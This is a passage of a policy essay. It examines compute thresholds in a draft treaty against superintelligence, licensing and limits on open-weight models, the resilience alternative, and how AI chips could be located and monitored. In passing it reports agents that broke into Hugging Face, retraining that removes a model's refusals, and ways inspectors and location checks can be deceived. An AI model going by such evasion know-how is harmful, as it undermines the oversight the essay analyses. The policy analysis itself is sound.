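They also concede that the approach may fall short if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Suppose an ability takes $1 billion worth of compute today. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, the price falls to $1 million in just under five years. A company could then develop the ability while spending a thousandth of the amount that would bring it under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that strict rules on possessing and using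 powerful models might conceivably be needed then, that these would seriously threaten personal liberty, and that they have no very good answer. People who expect this to happen think regulating the largest companies isn't enough, and they want a threshold set at a fixed level of ability.

### The numbers in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty with such a line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its chip limit uses Nvidia's H100 processor as the unit.

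| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Exempt |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only at monitored sites |

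The prohibition begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the prohibition's limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

This is backwards by Heim and Koessler's rule, because the crudest measure triggers the strictest duty at an unusually low threshold. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and they set the threshold low because setting it too high could be disastrous. They describe their figures as guesses that need further study. Their caution is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but it is a reason to lower any threshold, so it doesn't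 explain why this one should be 10^24 rather than 10^23.

The chip limit is easier to justify because it follows from the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore do exempt training easily, but prohibited training in secret would take years. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists.

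Better algorithms gradually break this arrangement. Let T0 be the compute that a given ability requires when the treaty starts, and let g be the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces that requirement each year. After t years the requirement is

T(t) = T0 / g^t

The draft uses an estimate of g = 3. After one year, a permitted run of just under 10^24 FLOP can then achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed for an ability that was just inside the prohibition falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years, when 3^t reaches 100. From then on, anybody can train a model with that ability legally, without telling anyone, in about a week on 16 chips.

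The coalition could respond by lowering the chip limit so that secret training of such a model would still take two years. The limit would then have to fall as fast as the compute requirement, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after about 2.5 years. With faster algorithmic progress, it would have to reach these levels sooner.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed (g) | Years until an exempt run buys an ability prohibited at the start | Years until the 16-chip limit falls to one chip |
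|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Scher and colleagues set the prohibition below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave some room for better algorithms, so these figures aren't forecasts of a catastrophe. If models become dangerous at the capability that 10^26 FLOP could produce at the start (an invented figure), exempt runs reach that capability only after 8.4 years at g = 3, or 3.3 years at g = 16. A larger safety margin delays the problem, but the limit still has to be lowered eventually.

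Inference compute and distillation could make the problem arrive sooner. Someone might use an old open model's answers to train a small but capable model in an exempt run. The treaty also relies on restricting training while letting people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues say that if a finished model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously have that ability, but each new generation needs to be assessed again.

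### Why estimates of progress differ

Estimates of g can differ widely, partly because researchers can hold different things constant. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers on the subject and no agreement about which kind of performance to measure. Measuring how well models predict text produces a smooth trend, but that trend is little help in judging danger. Tests of programming or biology are closer to what regulators care about, but scores can jump suddenly, and developers can train their models to do well on them.

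Estimates of g also depend on whether they include techniques applied after pretraining, which can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose pretraining methods improve by a factor of three in a year. If later techniques add a factor of two, g is 6, and if they add a factor of five, g is 15. Estimates of 3 and 16 could therefore both be accurate if only the second includes later techniques. The estimate that includes them is probably more relevant to the treaty, since an attacker would use every technique available. But it would be a mistake to treat a one-off fivefold gain from a new technique as a yearly rate.

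Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an even larger number, from an OpenAI researcher who likened the reasoning approach behind o1 to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because part of the gain comes from the extra inference compute the model uses each time it answers.

Progress is also uneven. The study from which Scher and colleagues take their factor of three estimated that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. If another invention of that size arrived on top of the usual improvement, the 4.2 years in the table would shrink to 2.4, possibly with little warning.

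No such rate can continue forever, though. At g = 3 for twenty years, one H100 could train the model that was prohibited at the start in about a third of a second, which is hard to believe. Training such a model must take some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues suspect current methods are still far above that minimum, because people learn from much less data than AI models do. Negotiators would therefore have to sign a treaty without knowing whether its compute limits would last one year or ten.

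### From limits on chips to limits on research

Scher and colleagues argue that if compute requirements keep falling, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. They doubt that anybody could monitor home computers and say it would be morally undesirable anyway. So they propose to stop the fall in requirements by restricting the research that causes it.

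The draft would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training a model across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

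To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where some of them work, and place auditors in certain organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the relevant group is small. They estimate that about 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies and 70,000 people attend the main conferences, though tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

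If the restrictions worked, they would make the compute thresholds much more stable. If they reduced g from 3 to 1.2, it would be 25 years, rather than 4.2, before an exempt run could reach the ability prohibited at the start, and the chip limit would take 15 years to fall to one chip. The heaviest burden would fall on thousands of specialists, while everyone else could keep an unmonitored computer at home. Someone who accepts that the danger is real could reasonably consider this the less intrusive option.

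The limit on research is much vaguer than the limit on compute it is meant to protect. Two inspectors can agree on whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP but may disagree on whether a paper would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), especially if the same method also improves medical software. The draft lets the technical body's director-general immediately change the compute thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The restrictions might also expand to approaches to AI that need few chips, such as systems modelled on the brain. These powers make sense when the technology is unpredictable, but they mean the treaty's text doesn't fix how much research it restricts.

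If a better training method leaks out, the compute requirement falls permanently, because no one can undo a discovery. The coalition then has to lower its thresholds or tighten the research rules. A ban that only slows progress therefore postpones the question of whether to monitor home computers. When the question returned, Scher and colleagues could still say that such monitoring is wrong. This is a real limit, but it comes from a separate moral belief about privacy, not from their case for the treaty. They also write that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and anyone who took that literally would have trouble explaining why privacy should come first.

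The historical precedents that Scher and colleagues cite don't show whether a ban on research could last. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on encryption, but only until 1996. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show such measures are possible, not that they will work. A US ban on publishing AI research would also face the courts' strong presumption against prior restraint.

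A compute limit can require restrictions on research, depending on how long the limit has to last. No fixed threshold can hold ability constant for decades while algorithms improve, so a government with that aim has to restrict research as well. A government that wanted only a few years to prepare could cap compute, leave research alone and let the cap lapse once algorithms had overtaken it. At g = 3 it would get about four years, and at g = 16 less than two. The EU and California need no research ban to keep their thresholds useful, because those thresholds determine whom regulators examine and can rise as the largest models grow. The objection that compute thresholds lead to policing research therefore applies to the treaty but not to these laws.

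## Licensing, open weights and the step from one restriction to the next

A government that cannot keep a compute limit fixed may instead try to control who gets the finished model. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such control would also have to keep expanding. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded that AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some of their products. Thompson didn't say exactly which restrictions he wanted, so Kapoor and Narayanan worked out what a government would have to do.

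### How the sequence is supposed to run

They call the policy they oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most hands by restricting access to them. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three marks:

1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harms that somebody expects, not harms that have happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
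2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model burdens the company that built it and its ordinary users, when the culprit would be a criminal who misused it.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. If a legislature required licences after a model had helped in a real attack, the law would have only the second mark. An executive order requiring licences before any attack would have all three.

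Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force. They argue that it has been at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are public, and rivals, especially governments, can match the leading models within months.

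A government that limits what companies may release will therefore find the same abilities elsewhere. It then has to restrict open weights, and perhaps also APIs, the interfaces through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. This requires a licensing system with continuing authority over which models anyone may release. Kapoor and Narayanan think the government might soon be deciding what research people may share. They ask whether proponents of restrictions would support limits on open weights, approval for every new model, or restrictions on researchers moving between countries. If proponents can't say where they would stop, it is reasonable to expect their demands to grow.

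Whether one restriction leads to the next depends on what the government wants. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves put voluntary tests before release low on their scale, because the tests could give defenders time to prepare. A government has to close every other route to the same ability if it wants to keep criminals from ever getting it, but not if it only wants to give defenders a few months.

The historical examples are mixed too. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption. But dynamite attacks helped the FBI expand its surveillance.

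The claim about bottlenecks is clearly true of copying, since anyone can duplicate published weights, but less clearly true of training, which still takes many specialised chips. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Kapoor and Narayanan think the existing chip controls do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because open models are only months behind.

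### What a lag of four months allows

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models in cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months, down from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The 7-month figure comes from attacks on simulated networks. In a 32-step attack that would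 take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish whether the gap is closing. They also cover only past performance, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. It did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

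Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability and an open model matches it four months later. Until then, a regulator lets only vetted defenders use the closed model. If the defenders need D months to protect themselves, the restriction shortens their exposure from D months to D − 4, or to zero if D is less than 4. The preparation times below are invented.

| Defender | Months exposed without the restriction (D) | Months exposed with it |
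|---|---|---|
| A browser maker that has to ship a fix | 1 | 0 |
| A hospital that has to replace old systems | 12 | 8 |
| A country that has to develop and distribute a vaccine | 36 | 32 |

The restriction is most useful to organisations that can already act quickly. It helps the hospital much less, and does almost nothing against an epidemic. It also does little against a hostile government that can build or steal an equally good model before the restriction ends. Everybody else has to wait up to four months for the model's ordinary uses so that defenders can have a head start. If the regulator spends three of those months deciding on a licence and gives defenders no access in that time, their head start is only one month.

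Restricting a closed model might also lengthen the lag before open models catch up. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). If open developers keep up by distilling closed models, restricting those models delays the open ones too. But even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how much of the lag depends on distillation.

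Licensing closed models can therefore give defenders time even if open models are unrestricted. It can also reduce the risk of accidents at the most advanced laboratories, where new abilities usually appear first. It can't permanently prevent misuse, because after a few months an attacker can download an open model with similar abilities and without the safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a government that wants to prevent misuse permanently has to go further than licensing closed models.

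### From closed models to open ones

The leading open models come from China, so an American ban on publishing weights would not affect them. Restricting them would require the United States to stop people from using Chinese models, or China to stop its companies from publishing them.

The US government considered the first option in 2025, when the Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. This would in effect have barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions were possible. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that by November officials were discussing a much lighter rule requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

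A ban on use would be poorly suited to preventing attacks, because criminals would ignore it while companies like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service, would obey it. The ban would better serve another of the officials' aims, keeping American companies from depending on Chinese technology, but that aim can't justify the ban as a defense against cyberattacks.

China has started on the second option. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on some of its most advanced AI. The thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Foreigners could still use some Chinese AI services through websites and APIs. Chinese companies have become more careful even before the rules are final.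 *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs.

These changes weaken the claim that AI has no bottleneck. A few companies train the leading open models, and their governments can pressure them. The changes also fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that restrictions will spread from closed models to open ones. One of China's proposed thresholds depends on whether a model ranks in the top ten, which has little to do with danger. All ten could be harmless, or the eleventh could be dangerous too. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees the models' cyber abilities as strategic assets, which would explain a threshold based on rank.

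Restricting weights leads to restricting research only if training becomes cheap. While few people can afford to copy a company's model, a government can forbid the company to publish its weights but let its scientists explain how they trained it. If better algorithms make training cheap, a lasting ban on publishing weights becomes hard to sustain, as a lasting compute limit does, and the government has to control research or abandon the ban. A government that uses licences only to give defenders a few extra months doesn't face that choice.

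### Where proponents draw the line

Proponents of licensing proposed a limit before Kapoor and Narayanan asked for one. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and his co-authors argued that governments should require licences only for the highest-risk AI activities, and only if the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They suggested a licence for wide deployment, like the approval a new drug needs, and possibly another for development. The second might be needed because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally. As a precedent, they cited the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before test flights.

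Adding a development licence is a step from one restriction to the next, but the reasons for it also limit its scope. The risks of theft and internal use justify the rules Anderljung and his co-authors had in mind, which cover a laboratory's security and risk assessments, but not rules about what a university may publish. The condition for starting is the weaker part of the proposal, because the risk has to pass "a high threshold of severity" that nobody has defined.

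Some critics saw no limit in the proposal. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* treats it as a plan for total government control and claims that it openly seeks regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. But Anderljung and his co-authors warned against capture and suggested ways to prevent it. The critic also concedes that their plan targets AI and hardware companies and leaves ordinary users alone.

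*Frontier AI Regulation* also contains a test that can limit restrictions on open weights. A capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what it would be without the model. This increase is the model's marginal risk. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. In 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors applied a marginal-risk test to open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration did the same and recommended that the government monitor open models instead of restricting them.

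Marginal risk, unlike a model's place in the top ten, bears directly on the reason for restricting it. A marginal-risk test rules out an American ban on models that only match what people can already download from China. But it shares the weakness of Buffon's cut-off, because it can allow a series of releases that together add a lot of risk. If each new open model makes attacks 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, and a regulator ignores any increase below 10%, every release passes. After ten releases, attacks are 63% more likely to succeed than at the start. The regulator could instead compare each model with a fixed baseline from an earlier year, but it would then be blaming the tenth developer for risk that the other nine had added.

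The evidence has also changed since 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither finding measures marginal risk, which depends on what the same attackers could have done without the model, and at what price. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, though they accept that language models are a real improvement. Still, a government can no longer assume that open models add very little risk.

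The release of Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in July 2026 that he had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants governments to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

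Amodei's third measure works as a capability trigger for open weights, which answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about whether proponents would restrict them. However, the same test would affect open and closed models differently. A developer can restrict or withdraw a dangerous closed model but not one that people have already downloaded, so an open model that failed the test would probably have to stay unpublished. As models improve, more will fail, so a policy that bans no category of model could eventually block every open model near the frontier.

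Amodei could avoid that result if the test took account of defences. Anderljung and his co-authors noted that a model becomes less risky as society gets better at coping with what it can do, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be safe the next. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a staged release. American laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This turns a ban into a delay for models that eventually pass. But a delay much longer than the lag would protect nobody unless Chinese developers also waited.

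### Howard's objection about power

Laboratories with closed models would gain from tighter rules on open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard raised a deeper objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that licensing would be most dangerous if AI became as powerful as its proponents expect.

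Howard starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the full model from the public and offer only a restricted service. The few people with full access can then do far more than everyone else, including build the next model faster. If AI becomes extremely powerful, their advantage becomes political power. Others will try to steal the model, train their own, or get appointed to the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. He expects such an imbalance to end in violence or subjection.

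In the corrected expected-value test, the harm Howard fears is part of R, the harm from new risks that a measure creates. But his argument has the same form as the lead-time argument, because he warns of an irreversible harm that nobody has observed and wants governments to avoid it in advance. He doesn't estimate how likely licensing is to cause it. He also acknowledges that data, money and computing power already concentrate AI in a few companies, so only the concentration that licensing adds counts against it.

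Part of what Howard feared has since happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview for selected organisations, and only a small group initially received Astra's advanced cyber abilities. If open models catch up within four to seven months, the selected organisations hold a given ability alone for only that long, and the protection from restricting it lasts no longer. A government that suppressed open models everywhere would prolong both, so Howard's objection is much stronger against a lasting ban than against a short delay.

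Howard would instead regulate only the deployment of models, including deployment inside the developer's own company. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes deploying a model, which means running it as part of a system that can affect the world, from releasing it, which means handing over its weights and code. A law on deployment could have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It would do little about a criminal who downloads a model and uses it in an attack, because the attack is already illegal.

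Howard argues that people should be free to modify models, and gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model. Developers retrained it in about 0.03% of its original training time, and it stopped repeating the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. A proponent of restrictions can answer that the same method removes a model's refusal to help with weapons.

### Resilience as the alternative

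Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They think nonproliferation is brittle because a single leak or cheaper training method can defeat it, while resilience spreads defences across many places.

In cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted testing of the systems that schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses rely on, and more rewards for people who find and report flaws. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Better software, automated testing and faster patching eventually reduced the danger without anyone having to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. For Firefox, resilience could mean getting fixes to users sooner after they appear in the public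 code. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Open models can therefore be part of the defence too. Papadatos, a critic of dangerous open releases quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Kapoor and Narayanan would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking access to dangerous substances and having trusted experts look for gaps. They argue that an attacker who gets information from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Amodei doubts these defences will be enough. In Anthropic's statement of its position, he worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available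 materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right about the materials, screening orders won't stop the attack. He says tests before release should settle such questions, and nobody should assume the answer beforehand.

Resilience measures can also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. A law requiring every supplier to screen its customers would be precautionary and would burden laboratories that have no connection with AI, so it would have two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. They can reply that the burden is small and that screening protects against attacks of every kind. That is a good reply, but it depends on weighing the burden against the benefit, as a proponent of licensing would.

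In their essay, they discuss misuse and say little about loss of control. Some defences would work against both, since a well-protected server is harder for either a hacker or an escaped AI agent to enter. Those defences would be much less useful against a system that could outwit the people defending the server. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also write that they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Proponents of early restriction are worried about outcomes much worse than the median, so even an accurate forecast of the median wouldn't address their concern.

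Resilience is also hard to put into practice. It needs legislators, agencies, companies and local services to work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. They note that federal agencies haven't taken concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both sides support. A restriction on a few companies is tempting because it is easier to impose. A fair comparison would be between restrictions and resilience programmes that a government would actually enforce and fund.

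Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they warn that governments may be forced into extraordinary measures if they neglect resilience. In their earlier essay, they wrote that governments must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise, and praised the curbs on automated trading that followed a sudden stock market crash in 2010. But neither they nor Howard names a test result or event that would justify requiring a licence or limiting open weights.

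Their three marks suggest that a limit on open weights might be justified if tests had demonstrated the danger, defenders needed more time to prepare than the lag allows, no less restrictive measure would protect people, and a legislature had approved the limit. A model that demonstrably let a novice make a pandemic virus from common materials would probably meet the first three conditions. If Kapoor and Narayanan would still oppose limiting such a model, they should explain to proponents what further evidence they would need.

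## How far the monitoring of chips would have to reach

A government can enforce a compute cap or a worldwide halt only against people whose chips it can find. Many proponents think inspectors would only need to watch a few chip makers and the larger data centres. Critics expect the search to widen until it covers everybody with a computer. The proposals and the debate about them involve seven layers of monitoring.

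| Layer | Whom inspectors observe | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chip makers, dealers and buyers | Who bought how many chips |
| Registers of data centres | Data-centre owners | Where the chips are supposed to be |
| Location checks | Operators of the chips | Whether a chip is still where it should be |
| Checks on computation | Operators and perhaps their customers | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one |
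| Physical inspection | Data-centre staff | Whether the records are true |
| Interviews | AI researchers | Whether anyone is working on forbidden methods |
| Consumer computers | Potentially everyone | Whether somebody is training a model at home |

### Finding the chips

Monitoring sales records would intrude little on privacy, because sellers already keep them, and investigators can learn a good deal from them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the research group C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one company based in Singapore, which denies any wrongdoing. US law requires an export licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but not for sales between American companies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments make "reasonable efforts" to monitor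 sales. Buyers wouldn't have to register single chips, because the drafters expect few chips to be unaccounted for once officials have found the larger clusters.

A sales record doesn't show where a chip went, so the draft adds a register. Within 120 days, each country would have to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared data centres and list the chips' types, locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and get approval to move any AI chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Existing duties are far lighter. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, for example, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but not which chips they own.

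Location checks can show whether a chip has left its registered site. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 4,500 kilometres away. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not nearer.

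The method works only if the answer comes from the chip being checked. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can confirm cryptographically that hardware is genuine, but only for the company's two latest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100, which the draft treaty uses as its unit, is from an older generation.

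Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and it can't switch a chip off. When it was still voluntary, Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, Nvidia required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't said what happens to a firm that refuses, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

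Congress is close to requiring something similar. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but not for chips that stay in the United States.

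The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March didn't require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its sponsors nonetheless present the Act as a mandate for location verification, Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that lists periodic audits at the buyer's site as one acceptable mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose it, up from 180 days in the 2025 draft. Later negotiations reportedly changed little.

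In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are impossible.

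Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate any advanced chip and a check before the chip connected. The case for tracking supports this bill too, because a location check only reveals a smuggled chip, whereas licensing could make it useless. But whoever issued the licences could also stop honest owners from using their chips, so the aim of preventing smuggling doesn't by itself limit how much control a government should have.

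The Chip Security Act is meant to keep chips out of China, and people can support it without fearing that AI will cause extinction. The March text would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who supports a pause in AI development, wants this record-keeping to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

### Checking what the chips do

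Inspectors who know where a chip is still don't know what it computes. Scher and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, or asking the operator to declare its jobs and then rerunning some of them. Inspectors could also connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables would largely prevent training while letting customers use existing models.

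Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that would withstand a capable government afraid of being caught, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off. Having inspectors on site would be intrusive for the operator, but there is a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

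Checking what people do with a finished model is harder and affects far more people. If models become good enough to do AI research, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, and might need to see what customers ask the model to do. Some AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. A treaty that relied on such screening would reach every customer of a monitored data centre, even if the number of monitored chips stayed the same.

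Current rules focus on who uses the chips. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Operators must therefore know where their customers are, but neither this rule nor the Chip Security Act requires them to show what the chips compute.

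Physical inspection is the oldest technique, but people can deceive inspectors too. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspectors. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, which would give owners less time to move or disguise equipment.

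The draft treaty would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

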